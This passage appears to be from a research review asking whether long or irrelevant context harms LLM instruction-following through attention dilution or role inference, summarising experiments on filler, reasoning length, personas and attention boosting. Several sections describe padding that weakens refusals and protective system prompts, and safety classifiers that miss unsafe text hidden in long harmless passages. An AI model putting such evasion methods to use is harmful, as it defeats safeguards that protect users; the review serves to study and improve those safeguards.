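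Token count can't explain why whitespace lowered scores by 23 points when the same amount of ordinary text lowered them by less than 2. Liu offers no specific cause. Long runs of spaces may be too rare in training for models to process well. They may also signal that the document has ended, or that it is a form with an answer missing, since that is usually the case when text trails off into blank space. Either way, whitespace is a poor substitute for neutral text, and some of the losses that Du and colleagues attributed to length may be specific to whitespace. Liu did not test visible text on MMLU beyond 4,000 tokens, so length itself could still affect reasoning.

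### Larger models

Du and colleagues also tested three commercial models with whitespace. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and none on the variable sums, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school mathematics. The Claude model they tested fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. Guessing among MMLU's four options would score about 25%, so the model was not just losing track of the question and guessing. It may often have failed to choose an option at all, which would suggest that the whitespace changed how it interpreted the task.

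Strong models handled irrelevant text much better in experiments from 2026. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) used a benchmark that hides simple facts about people and objects in the prose of books. Cutting only irrelevant prose until a quarter of the prompt was left raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 20% to 28% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 33% to 43%. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at about 73%, and GPT-5.5 moved only from 93% to 95%. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve, but Opus still failed more than a quarter of the questions after most of the irrelevant text was removed.

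The position of the task can matter more than the amount of text around it. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem among other problems with worked solutions. When the target problem came last, nine models solved 86% to 100% of the problems, even with 64,000 tokens in front of it. When it was in the middle, the accuracy of Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash fell to 8% at that length, though several models from DeepSeek and Moonshot hardly declined.

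In the first five models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of the errors made when the target problem was in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems. This is consistent with the surrounding problems competing with the target, but the models may also have misjudged which problem the user wanted solved. A standing instruction is more vulnerable to dilution than a question at the end of a prompt, because it is usually far from the point where the model must act on it.

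Other controls also attribute most of the damage to content:

- *Repeated tasks.* In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), models had to process many items in one prompt. Adding enough noise to more than double the prompt's length barely changed their success, provided the number of items stayed the same.
- *Short prefixes.* *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports that the main harm from an irrelevant passage stops growing at about 50 tokens, far too few for an effect of volume.
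- *Images.* *Back to the Question* (2026) compares distracting images with solid black ones of the same size. The content of the images accounted for 69% to 81% of the lost accuracy. The rest could come from length, or from the oddity of being shown black rectangles.

Some models stop answering when prompts get very long. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) filled prompts with facts about thousands of invented solar systems, guilds and creatures, then asked about individual facts. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini Flash and three other models had nearly perfect recall up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. As a model approached its own limit, refusals rose from 0% to between 79% and 90%, but the models never invented a fact. An experiment that counted only correct answers would record these refusals as lost information, even though refusing to answer is different from answering wrongly.

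### Less checking after irrelevant text

Irrelevant text can also shorten a model's reasoning and lower its accuracy. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested five reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, on 400 olympiad mathematics problems. The problems appeared either alone or after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays. All five models reasoned more briefly after the plays. Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning shrank from an average of 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. The reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shrank by about half, and its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. On easier problems, just a few hundred tokens of filler shortened Qwen's reasoning by 18%.

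Much of the missing reasoning was checking. On the easier problems, an older model, Qwen3-32B, reached its first candidate answer after about 700 tokens with the plays and 800 without them, but with the plays it wrote far less afterwards. Rodionov and colleagues then removed the last 64 tokens from its nearly finished reasoning and let the model continue with different amounts of filler in the prompt. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no filler, 26% with 128 tokens and 46% with 16,000. The word "wait", which often introduces a check, became half as common. The model also became more confident in the same reasoning. It gave its highest confidence rating to 85% of the partial solutions it had written after the plays when the prompt contained 16,000 tokens of filler, compared with 41% when it contained none.

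The plays barely came up in the reasoning, apart from a few brief remarks that *Coriolanus* had nothing to do with the problem. Rodionov and colleagues found no other sign that the plays influenced the model's thinking. When they replaced the plays with olympiad lemmas and proofs, the two models they tested reasoned just as briefly. These results are strong evidence against the idea that the models had picked up a character or an attitude from Shakespeare.

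These experiments don't rule out a semantic effect, because the model could have inferred something from the form of the prompt. Rodionov and colleagues labeled the inserted text "Old data" and put the problem after it. Requests that follow a long pasted document may usually call for a quick answer, and a model could learn to give one whatever the document is about. Its written reasoning might not mention this, since it doesn't necessarily include everything that affects the answer. Changing the subject of the filler can't test this explanation, because the lemmas and the plays are both long documents placed before the question.

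Dilution doesn't explain this result well either. The request to reason step by step came after the filler, right next to the problem, and a few hundred tokens of Shakespeare are unlikely to take much attention from it. If the model had lost track of the problem, it should also have become less confident, but it became more confident. Asking much more forcefully for thorough reasoning made gpt-oss-120b write slightly more in both conditions, but its reasoning was still 51% shorter after the plays.

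Further training almost stopped long irrelevant passages from shortening a model's reasoning. Rodionov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on reasoning examples, many of them preceded by irrelevant plays or conversations. Before this training, the model reasoned for 1,908 tokens after a long passage of Shakespeare and 2,671 without it. Afterward, the figures were 2,806 and 2,869. Accuracy still fell slightly, from 96.1% to 93.8%. Brief reasoning after a long passage therefore looks more like a learned behavior than a fixed limit of the architecture, although the training could also have changed how the model distributes its attention.

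An assistant that checks less looks like one that has taken on a hurried character. Here the model also checked less after text that described no such character, so a loss of care after a long prompt does not by itself show that the model inferred a new role.

### The problem of neutral filler

Even meaningless text can work as a cue. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how one model persuades another. After Qwen2.5-7B answered a multiple-choice question correctly, Hunyuan-7B sent it a message arguing for a wrong answer, with or without the reasoning behind the message. They also tried replacing the reasoning with other material, including padding, random tokens and a repeated conclusion, each with exactly as many tokens as the original reasoning.

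| Material in place of the reasoning | Share of cases in which the wrong answer won |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The original reasoning | 65.8% |
| Padding tokens | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding and random tokens produced about four fifths of the gain from real reasoning. In further tests, persuasion rose almost steadily as Zhao and colleagues increased the padding from 20 to 1,000 tokens. They attribute this to a length bias, meaning that longer messages persuade models more. If so, the padding's length serves as evidence about the speaker.

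Dilution could explain the same result, because the padding may draw attention from the original question and make the model less likely to keep its correct answer. Putting the padding before the question, outside the persuader's message, would help to separate the two explanations. The padding would still draw attention from the question, but it would no longer make the persuader's argument look longer.

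Filler can improve performance. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), rows of dots or numbers made DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 more accurate when placed between a question and its answer, but had no effect when placed before the question. A model can apparently use the extra tokens to keep working on a question it has already read. Added length therefore gives the model room for computation but also competes for its attention, and an experiment may measure the combined effect.

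The choice of token also affects the results. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), more than 64 padding tokens severely damaged the performance of every tested model except Llama-3.1-8B, which did best with them. Llama had no dedicated padding token, so its end-of-text marker served as padding. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) cites work in which meaningless tokens at the end of a prompt could either trigger or prevent a jailbreak (an attack that gets a model to ignore its safety training). Random strings are therefore a risky control in experiments on refusal.

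Coherent prose avoids those oddities, but it has an authorial voice that can itself act as a role cue. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) reports that long first-person narratives shift a model's conversational style, even when its answers remain correct and within policy. A novel used as filler might therefore distort a test of character even if it doesn't affect a test of arithmetic. The essays that Du and colleagues used raise the same concern, since they are often first-person advice from a confident author.

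The same filler text can also be more or less neutral depending on how the prompt introduces it. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) added random encyclopedia text to questions about images, and the text had a stronger effect when the prompt presented it as possibly related to the image.

Researchers can't tell by reading a filler whether it is equally likely under every role, but they can test several fillers that share only their length, as Liu did with numbers, words and repeated sentences. If all of them change behavior by the same amount, length is a plausible cause. Researchers can also add each filler to a prompt without the instruction, where dilution of that instruction can't explain any change in behavior.

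### Instructions and character

Fewer experiments measure the effect of length on behavior. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave AI agents harmful tasks along with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10%. GPT-5's stayed very high. Refusal is largely a product of training, so it is unclear what instruction the padding could have diluted. It is also unclear why role inference would make one model more cautious and another less so in response to the same meaningless text.

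A general breakdown in performance better explains at least part of the change. At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's performance on harmless tasks had halved and Grok 4 Fast's had fallen to zero. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. The kind of padding also mattered for GPT-4.1-nano, which completed harmful tasks better amid fiction or encyclopedia text than amid random tokens, even though random tokens carry the least meaning.

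*Constitutional adapters* (2026) covers a case closer to a standing instruction. A protective system prompt became less effective against jailbreaks as padding grew, and eventually the model did worse than it did with the same padding and no system prompt. Dilution by volume could explain why the prompt became less effective, but not why the model ended up doing worse with it than without it.

Adding other instructions can make a model less likely to follow a given one, even when the prompt isn't especially long. Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 simple rules at once, such as word limits and required phrases. With 80 or more, no model followed all of them in a single response. That standard is severe, because a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all 80 in fewer than 2% of its responses. The result shows that models don't reliably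 follow every rule in a long list, but not that any particular rule has lost most of its influence.

The evidence on character suggests that length has little effect by itself. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured how often 14 models wrongly agreed with users. Adding 32,000 tokens of analytical conversation lowered the rate by an average of 1.45 points. In 13 of the 14 models, the rate was higher after conversation with persona content than after conversation about science and engineering. The experiment tested only one length, and an average near zero can hide opposite changes in individual models. Eliav also summarizes a set of 80,433 trials by Prasad (2026), in which length reliably affected wrongful agreement only in models with fewer than about 20 to 24 billion active parameters. Whether the added conversation leaned toward agreement or correction mattered considerably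 more than its length.

Length experiments are most informative when the added text doesn't change the model's behavior. Suppose the company replaces the 6,000-token description of the release engineer with 6,000 tokens of varied neutral text, and the assistant still asks before nearly every deletion. Length alone cannot have caused the original change in that model. That leaves the description's content, acting through competition, role inference or both. If the assistant does ask less often, the cause remains unclear, because the filler may have diluted the instruction, implied something about the task or been unfamiliar to the model.

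The experiment has to test the behavior in question, because an assistant that retrieves facts well may still fail to follow a rule. A question about the river's code tells the model which fact to find, but a request to clear out old builds doesn't mention the rule about asking first, so the model has to remember to apply it. The loss of checking in *Reasoning Shift* suggests that unprompted habits can weaken even when a model understands the task and has all the information it needs.

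## Experiments that change role cues at equal length

To run the reverse of a length experiment, an experimenter writes two additions that have the same number of tokens but imply different things about the role, puts them in the same position and format, and compares the model's behavior. The amount of added text can't explain a difference in behavior, whereas role inference predicts a difference and its direction.

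Matching prompts for length rules out the amount of text as the cause of a difference in behavior, but not competition for attention, because two 500-token texts can draw very different amounts of attention away from an instruction. A study therefore needs further controls before it can attribute the difference to the role. The same applies when a study replaces a model's earlier replies with others of equal length, or compares the internal features that two length-matched prompts activate.

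### Reminding a trading agent of its mandate

Safder, Gull and colleagues (2026), in *FINPERSONA-BENCH*, had language models trade one simulated asset for 200 days. Each model played one of three investors: a guardian who protects capital, an architect who trusts a system, or a commander who chases growth. Some agents received their instructions only once, in the system prompt. Others also received a short mandate after each day's market data, such as "Protect the principal. Avoid volatility." for the guardian.

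A daily mandate could work through its content or because it comes last in the prompt. To separate these possibilities, Safder and colleagues gave another group of agents a daily notice of the same length in the same place, with lines such as "Past performance does not guarantee future results" but no instructions. They ran this test on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a flat market, where prices give little reason to trade, with five random seeds for each investor. They scored agents by the average distance, in percentage points, between an agent's share of cash and a target.

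| Investor and target cash share | Instructions given once | Notice every day | Mandate every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian, 100% | 90.3 | 95.0 | 73.0 |
| Architect, 50% | 40.9 | 45.4 | 39.4 |
| Commander, 20% | 18.8 | 19.1 | 30.0 |

The mandate moved the guardian 17 points closer to its target and the commander 11 points further from its target. The notice, which had the same length and position as the mandate, moved all three investors a small but statistically detectable distance away from their targets (p = 0.041). Length and position therefore can't explain why the mandate had opposite effects on the guardian and the commander.

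Safder and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognize each investor from the reasons agents wrote for their trades. It gave the intended investor an average probability of 66.5% when agents received their instructions once, 62.7% with the daily notice and 87.3% with the daily mandate. These figures describe only the agents' writing. In Qwen2.5-7B, daily mandates appeared to restore the investor's language, but the trading scores got worse in all three simulated markets.

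The cash targets are also an uncertain measure of whether an agent stayed in its role. The guardian's instructions never mention holding only cash, and they describe an investor who likes index funds and bonds. The commander's mandate includes "If the trend breaks, SELL", which would move the agent into cash. An average distance of 30 points from the commander's target means the agent sometimes held too much cash, because cash can fall at most 20 points below that target. An agent that seems to have left its role may therefore be following its mandate. When Safder and colleagues replaced the cautious investor's personality with two sentences that included the cash target, all three models they tested met the target exactly, with or without reminders.

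The notice may not have been neutral either. It also told the agents that they were in a simulation and that the portfolio values were hypothetical, and an investor might well take more risk with hypothetical money. The guardian's average cash holding fell from 9.7% to 5.0%, which could reflect either that effect or slight distraction by a few extra lines.

Even a perfectly neutral notice would not separate context dilution from role inference. Repeating the mandate daily draws more attention to it, as repeating any instruction would, but it also gives the agent new evidence that the role still applies after a long run of market data. A more informative control would repeat the mandate's words every day but attribute them to a different fund. The words would draw a similar amount of attention but would no longer describe the agent's own job.

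The agents' prompts may not have grown. Safder and colleagues attribute the drift to accumulating market data, but they describe the agent without reminders as stateless, with each decision depending only on its standing instructions and the current day's data. If so, its prompt didn't grow between day 1 and day 200, and accumulated text can't have diluted the mandate. In a simulated crash, the gap in losses between agents with and without reminders grew to 4.4 times its early size, but accumulated losses can diverge in that way even if the agents' behavior differs by a constant amount.

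The number of reminders mattered less than whether the agent had just read one. For the commander, the classifier's average probability was 49.5% without reminders and about 59% when the mandate appeared every 100, 25 or 5 days. It rose to 93.5% when the mandate appeared every day. A gradual gain in attention or buildup of evidence would not produce that pattern. The pattern would make sense if the agent was partly repeating the wording of a mandate it had just read.

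### Self-descriptions against unrelated prose

*The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) used a fuller set of controls to study how a model's description of itself affects its choices. Ten models wrote descriptions of their values, preferences and ways of deciding. Each also answered 110 questions with two short options, such as a memorable rounded figure or the exact awkward one.

Babu and colleagues measured each model's usual choices under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", then replaced that prompt with various texts. Their fidelity score is 1 if the model chooses each option exactly as often as before, and 0 if it reverses every choice with certainty.

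| System prompt | Average fidelity to the model's usual choices |
|---|---|
| The usual prompt, tested again | 0.979 |
| None | 0.960 |
| 529 words about ocean currents | 0.954 |
| 537 words describing everyday scenes | 0.943 |
| Another model's self-description, about 500 words | 0.926 |
| The model's own self-description, about 500 words | 0.918 |

The retest is needed to interpret the other rows, because a model that answers with some randomness never matches itself perfectly. Most of the remaining drop with the ocean-currents prose also occurred with no system prompt. Self-descriptions changed the choices more than either kind of prose did, and a model's own description had about the same effect as another model's.

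Length can't easily explain these differences, because fidelity with unrelated prose stayed between 0.942 and 0.954 as the prose grew from about 100 words to nearly 2,000. Every text also replaced the usual prompt, so there was no standing instruction to dilute.

At about 500 words, the result looked stronger against the encyclopedia-style text on ocean currents than against the sensory prose about everyday scenes. Self-descriptions lowered fidelity by 0.037 more than the encyclopedia-style text did, and nine of the ten models showed the difference. The gap with the sensory prose was 0.022, and its confidence interval included zero. At about 100 words, self-descriptions had no reliable extra effect over either kind of prose.

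Role inference also requires the model's behavior to move toward the role described. Babu and colleagues gave each model's self-description to other models and checked whether the recipients' choices became more like the author's. On average they did not, and with descriptions of about 500 words, the recipients became slightly less like the author than they had been under the usual prompt. These descriptions shifted the probability of choosing an option by an average of 0.119 per question, compared with 0.094 for unrelated prose and 0.044 between two runs of the usual prompt. But in 15 of 20 pairings, the shift took the recipient further from the author. Each model tended to react to self-descriptions in its own way, largely regardless of which model had written them.

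The position of the text doesn't explain this failure. Babu and colleagues moved the self-descriptions from the system prompt to the user's message, just before the question, and still found no average gain. Listing the author's answers to all 110 questions did make other models closely match the author, by the same amount in either position, so the prompt could clearly change their choices.

More distinctive roles did have the predicted effect. Babu and colleagues wrote three policies of about 150 words each, for a cautious guardian, an adventurous pioneer and an impartial calculator of benefits. When one model followed a policy and a second model read it too, the second model's fidelity to the first rose by 0.198. It rose by 0.185 when the second model read only a self-description the first had written while following the policy. The same models' ordinary self-descriptions produced no gain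 on the same questions.

A likely reason is that ordinary self-descriptions fit most assistants about equally well, so each is weak evidence of which assistant wrote it. Babu and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't identify the reason, because the models that wrote under a policy had an explicit text to draw on and the policies left the readers much more room to change.

The policies also stated views on AI autonomy, moral concern and tradition, which the questions covered, and told the model to choose whatever fitted that outlook. A model could therefore get the answers right by applying the stated preferences, without needing to infer much about what such a character would want.

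The prose controls also have a gap. Self-descriptions are written in the first person and contain directives and sometimes reasons to decline a question. One model's self-description led it to refuse to state preferences. Prose about ocean currents has none of these features, so Babu and colleagues can't say how much of the extra effect comes from identity and how much from voice or instructions.

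### A mismatched profile of the same length

In *PsyAgent*, Meng and Chen (2026) replaced a role description with a different one of equal length. Their prompts gave a model a target personality on five standard traits, a matching fictional life history, and guidance for eight kinds of social situation. The model then answered a 120-item personality questionnaire. The model's score was 100 minus its average error across the five traits, in percentile points.

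With the full prompt, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 72.18. When Meng and Chen removed the life history, the score fell to 55.21. That drop alone is hard to interpret because the prompt lost tokens as well as information. They then inserted a life history written for a different personality, keeping the same headings and nearly the same length (an average of 513.92 tokens, compared with 514.27 for the original prompts). The model scored 55.73, so restoring the length recovered only about 3% of the loss.

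Shortening the prompt therefore can't be the only cause of the drop. But Meng and Chen warn that a mismatched profile can add contradictory cues. For example, a life history that suggests a reckless person would conflict with a prompt that otherwise describes a careful one. The score of 55.73 could reflect the absence of the right profile, interference from the wrong one, or both.

The model scored slightly higher with a mismatched life history than with none, which suggests that the contradictory cues were not very damaging. But some benefit from the familiar format could have hidden the damage. A life history of the same length with no bearing on personality would help separate these effects. The outcome was a questionnaire, so the result concerns how the model described its character, not how it would act in character.

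### A short role phrase and a longer response

A role cue can be so short that its length hardly matters. For *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took requests from real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, and made a second version of each without the role. In one pair, the only difference was the phrase "as a data scientist". Both versions of each request contained the same checkable constraints, such as a ban on commas or a fixed closing sentence, none of which mentioned the role.

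In all eight models, adding the role lowered the share of responses that met every constraint by 17 to 30 percentage points. The added length is a poor explanation, since a few extra words take almost no attention from the rest of a prompt. Direct contradiction is also a poor explanation, since nothing in "as a data scientist" contradicts a ban on commas. Ji and colleagues did not test a role-free phrase of the same length, but it would be surprising if an arbitrary four-word phrase had such a large effect.

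One example resembles the coding assistant's problem. A user asked for a regular expression (a pattern for searching text) and banned commas from the response. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. With the role "an analyst", it added an explanation containing four commas and a note that the pattern itself had none, as instructed. The model had kept track of the rule but applied it only to the pattern, much as a release engineer might apply "Ask before deleting files" only to unusual deletions.

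Roles also tend to make responses longer, and a longer response has more places for a comma. Response length is therefore a mediator, one of the ways in which the role has its effect, rather than a confound, an outside factor that happens to vary with the role. An experimenter who allowed only responses of equal length would remove part of the effect they were trying to measure.

Adjusting for a mediator, such as response length, still helps show how an effect comes about. The model's response becomes part of its context, so a role that lengthens the response could weaken the ban on commas through dilution.

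Ji and colleagues used about 33,000 checks of individual constraints to test how much response length contributed to the decline in compliance when a prompt assigns a role. With a role, the odds of meeting a constraint were about an eighth of the odds without one (odds ratio 0.124). At that ratio, a model that meets a constraint 90% of the time without a role would meet it about 53% of the time with one. After they adjusted for response length, the odds ratio was 0.127. Length therefore accounts for almost none of the decline, and dilution by the model's own response can explain little of it. The adjustment is imperfect because some constraints set the length of the response directly.

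The same adjustment gave a different result for made-up details such as citations and statistics. In the Qwen models, a role lowered the score for avoiding them by 0.06 on a five-point scale, and the drop almost disappeared after adjustment. This suggests that a role affects fabrication mainly by making the model elaborate, which gives it more opportunities to invent something.

The role reduced compliance most for constraints that apply throughout the text, such as forbidden words and length limits, and least for those on outer structure, such as titles. Ji and colleagues suggest that an expert's explanatory style competes with rules about the body of a response. Dilution could also contribute, since a rule that applies to every sentence has to keep affecting the output for longer than one about the title.

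### Controls for a length-matched study

A sound study starts with several paraphrases of each role description, because an experimenter who tests only one can't separate the effect of the role from the effect of its wording. Babu and colleagues describe a study by Luz de Araujo and Roth that compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". The personas changed behavior more than the paraphrases did. Experimenters need this comparison to support a claim about roles. The paraphrases should also have the same number of tokens under the tested model's tokenizer, since texts with the same number of words can differ in tokens.

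The format needs as much care as the length. In one experiment, Babu and colleagues showed models 30 of an author's past choices and always listed the chosen option first. The models then picked the first option in new questions 62.7% of the time, up from 49.5%, and became less like the author. Randomizing the order brought the rate back to about 51%. A rigid format can therefore change behavior in a way that looks like a response to the role.

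The most direct test of direction is to compare a role with a rival role of equal length. For the coding assistant, the test could use the two engineers described earlier, one proud of never delaying a release and the other proud of never having to undo one. Comparing both prompts with one that contains neither role would show whether each role has an effect or only one does. Meng and Chen's mismatched profile could not establish this by itself.

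The study also needs a control text that is irrelevant to the role but just as vivid. Detailed, emotional or commanding language may draw more attention than a dry passage, such as the one on ocean currents, whatever it implies about the model. For the release engineer, the control might describe an equally driven pastry chef in the same voice, with as many directives, and make clear that the chef has nothing to do with the assistant's job. A model might still pick up some of the chef's impatience, so a small effect from this control would not prove dilution.

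Finally, the study should measure outcomes that the prompt does not name, such as whether the assistant skips an optional test. The experimenter needs a good reason to expect those outcomes from the role, and such expectations can easily be wrong, as the cash targets in the trading study show. Before running any model, the experimenter can guard against this by showing the descriptions to people who don't know the hypothesis and recording which engineer they expect to skip the test.

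## Measuring and altering attention to the instructions

Matched prompts can show that content changes behavior, but not how the change happens inside the model. To study this, researchers have measured how much attention models give to their instructions and increased it to see whether compliance improves.

### Attention decay in long conversations

The idea that chatbots drift because they attend less to their instructions over time comes largely from *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Li and colleagues had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to reply in French or to respond with joy. To test a chatbot at a given round, they replaced the other speaker's latest message with a test question, and a short program scored how well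 the answer followed the instruction. In 200 conversations between copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, the chatbots gradually stopped following their instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo drifted less, but its score still fell by 10%.

To look for a cause, Li and colleagues tracked $\pi(t)$, the share of attention going to the system prompt. In the attention head they plotted, $\pi(t)$ stayed almost flat while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns.

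The system prompt's share of attention stayed almost flat while the chatbot wrote and dropped with the other speaker's text. If attention simply spread over more tokens, the share would fall smoothly with each new token, whoever wrote it. For example, a head that attended equally to every token would give a 100-token system prompt 10% of its attention at token 1,000 and 6.7% at token 1,500. Li and colleagues proved that, in a simplified transformer, the tokens a model generates stay close to the region of activation space that the system prompt occupies. Text from outside can expand that region, which they suggest is why attention to the system prompt drops. A new turn also brings a new request and new evidence about the conversation, so the drops fit role inference as well as dilution.

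The link between decaying attention and drifting behavior is also indirect. Li and colleagues measured drift in the 70-billion-parameter chat model but measured attention in a 7-billion-parameter one, using a single head and 12 conversations. They described the result as "merely the co-occurrence" of the two and offered attention decay as a hypothesis, which it remains in later work such as *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026).

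The chatbot also gradually adopted the other speaker's instruction as the conversation went on, which is hard to explain by dilution alone. If its own instruction had only faded, a chatbot told to reply in French should have returned to its default manner, not taken on the joyful tone assigned to the other speaker. The other speaker's cheerful messages may have competed with the chatbot's instruction, or the model may have inferred that it was taking part in a cheerful conversation.

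### Raising attention to the system prompt

If too little attention causes drift, adding attention should reduce it. Li and colleagues proposed *split-softmax*, which raises the system prompt's share from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1. If $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the attention weight that token $t$ gives to token $i$, the new weight is

$$\alpha'_{t,i} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{if } i \text{ is in the system prompt} \\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_{t,i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

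With $k = 0.5$, a share of 10% becomes 32% and a share of 64% becomes 80%. The new weights still sum to one, and the ratios between the weights of tokens within the system prompt don't change.

Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with repeating the system prompt before user messages and with classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. All three methods can damage a model's other abilities, so they compared settings that reduced accuracy on MMLU by the same amount. At these matched settings, split-softmax kept the chatbots at least as close to their instructions as the other methods did. It worked best early in the conversation, while repetition worked best later. This doesn't quite fit the attention-decay account, because split-softmax gives the largest relative boost when the system prompt's share of attention is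 lowest, which should be late in the conversation. But repetition had also added more copies of the prompt by then, so the comparison isn't a clean test of that account.

Better compliance after boosting attention to an instruction doesn't show that a loss of attention caused the original failure. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, tested a boost on instructions placed directly before a user's question, where there was little text to dilute them. They added a constant to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens in every head of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The success rate rose from 86.0% to 92.5% on persona tasks, from 69.3% to 88.0% on tasks that asked the model to express an emotion, and from 0% to 59.4% on jailbreak tasks. The original jailbreak refusals presumably came from safety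 training, not from a diluted instruction.

Too much attention to the instruction causes a different failure. Guardieiro and colleagues asked a model to answer a question about art as if it were sad, and used an older method called SpotLight to guarantee the instruction a minimum share of attention. With a minimum of 20%, the model defined art in a sad tone, but with 40% it described its sadness and did not answer the question.

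In a placebo-controlled experiment, Xiang (2026, *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*) gave Pythia-160m, a very small language model, two different prompts followed by identical text and measured how quickly the difference between the two sets of activations faded. After $t$ tokens the difference was roughly proportional to $t^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the rate of forgetting. In the deepest layer measured, $\alpha$ was 0.65, so the difference shrank to 22% of its size each time $t$ grew tenfold.

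Xiang then raised the prompt's attention scores by an amount that grew with the length of the text, enough to cancel the dilution that uniform attention would cause. As a placebo, Xiang applied the same boost to a stretch as long as the prompt at the start of the later text.

| Boost | Rate of forgetting ($\alpha$) | Difference left after a tenfold increase in distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 22% |
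| On later text (placebo) | 0.53 | 30% |
| On the prompt | 0.25 | 56% |

The placebo may have helped because text just after the prompt already carried some information from it. The much larger effect of boosting the prompt itself is good evidence that dilution makes a prompt's traces fade, at least in a model this small. But these traces include the effect of any difference between two prompts, even a single changed word, not just obedience to an instruction. The full boost also raised the model's perplexity by about 16%, meaning it predicted text less well.

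Xiang tested obedience separately by instructing the models to answer only in French. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 wrote 31% of its long answers entirely in French, and 94% with a mild boost to its attention to the instruction. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, a constant boost worked as well as one that grew to offset dilution. Xiang concludes that the benefit in conversations came from extra attention to the instruction, not from canceling the decline over time.

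Split-softmax and Xiang's boost on the prompt are also limited as tests of dilution because they raise attention to the whole system prompt. For the coding assistant, they would boost attention to the 6,000-token description of the release engineer as well as to "Ask before deleting files". If the assistant then asked more often, the cause could be the instruction or another cue in the prompt, so an informative test has to boost attention to the instruction alone.

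### Harmful text hidden in long inputs

The most complete study of attention and dilution concerns safety classifiers, or guardrails, which label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) embedded short unsafe texts in harmless Wikipedia passages and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 classifiers, the average share of unsafe texts detected fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. Performance on safe texts hardly changed on average.

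WildGuard's detection rate fell from 86.4% to 0.1%, while the rate for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell only from 83.7% to 68.9%. At the greatest length, WildGuard gave no usable verdict in about 40% of cases, which accounts for some of its errors.

Chen and colleagues then repeated each unsafe text until it filled the whole input, so the input grew but the proportion of unsafe text stayed the same. Detection fell from 85.4% to 67.5%, a drop of 18 points, compared with 51 points with harmless filler. They concluded that most of the larger drop comes from the shrinking proportion of unsafe text rather than from length.

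For six of the classifiers, they followed the effect through three stages:

- *Attention.* They averaged attention from the last input token, where the model forms its verdict, over all heads and layers. As the harmless filler grew, the unsafe text's share fell by a factor of between 3.0 and 5.1.
- *Verdict scores.* The margin by which the model's score for "unsafe" exceeded its score for "safe" shrank, and in several models it often became negative.
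- *Behavior.* The models detected fewer unsafe texts.

When the unsafe text was repeated instead, its attention share rose and the margins showed no general decline.

Length could lower all three measures without one causing the next, so Chen and colleagues controlled for it. The remaining correlations were 0.65 between attention and verdict scores, 0.83 between verdict scores and detection, and 0.56 between attention and detection. The 48 combinations of model and length behind these figures cover only six models, so consistent differences between the models could explain part of the correlations. Chen and colleagues call the evidence "mediation consistency, not strict causality".

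Chen and colleagues also hid parts of the input from the six classifiers, using inputs of about 8,000 to 32,000 words. With the full input visible, the classifiers detected 47.8% of unsafe texts. Detection rose to 70.2% when the researchers hid everything except the unsafe text and the standard template around it. When they instead left only an equal amount of random filler visible, the classifiers still answered "unsafe" 24.0% of the time. Shortening the input was therefore not enough to restore detection. The 24.0% rate also suggests that some of the original detections did not depend on reading the unsafe text.

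Hiding the filler removes both its meaning and the attention it receives. A second intervention changed only attention. Chen and colleagues selected the 5% of attention heads that most consistently favored unsafe text over filler. In those heads, they multiplied the attention weights from the last token to the unsafe text, then rescaled the weights to sum to one.

| Attention to the unsafe text multiplied by | Change in detection |
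|---|---|
| 2 | +1.5 points |
| 4 | +3.8 points |
| 8 | +6.4 points |

The same multiplication in an equal number of random heads lowered detection by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Attention in the selected heads therefore affects the verdict. But the largest gain was less than a third of the 22-point gain from hiding the filler, so most of the loss remains unexplained. Some of it could involve other heads, or attention from tokens before the last one.

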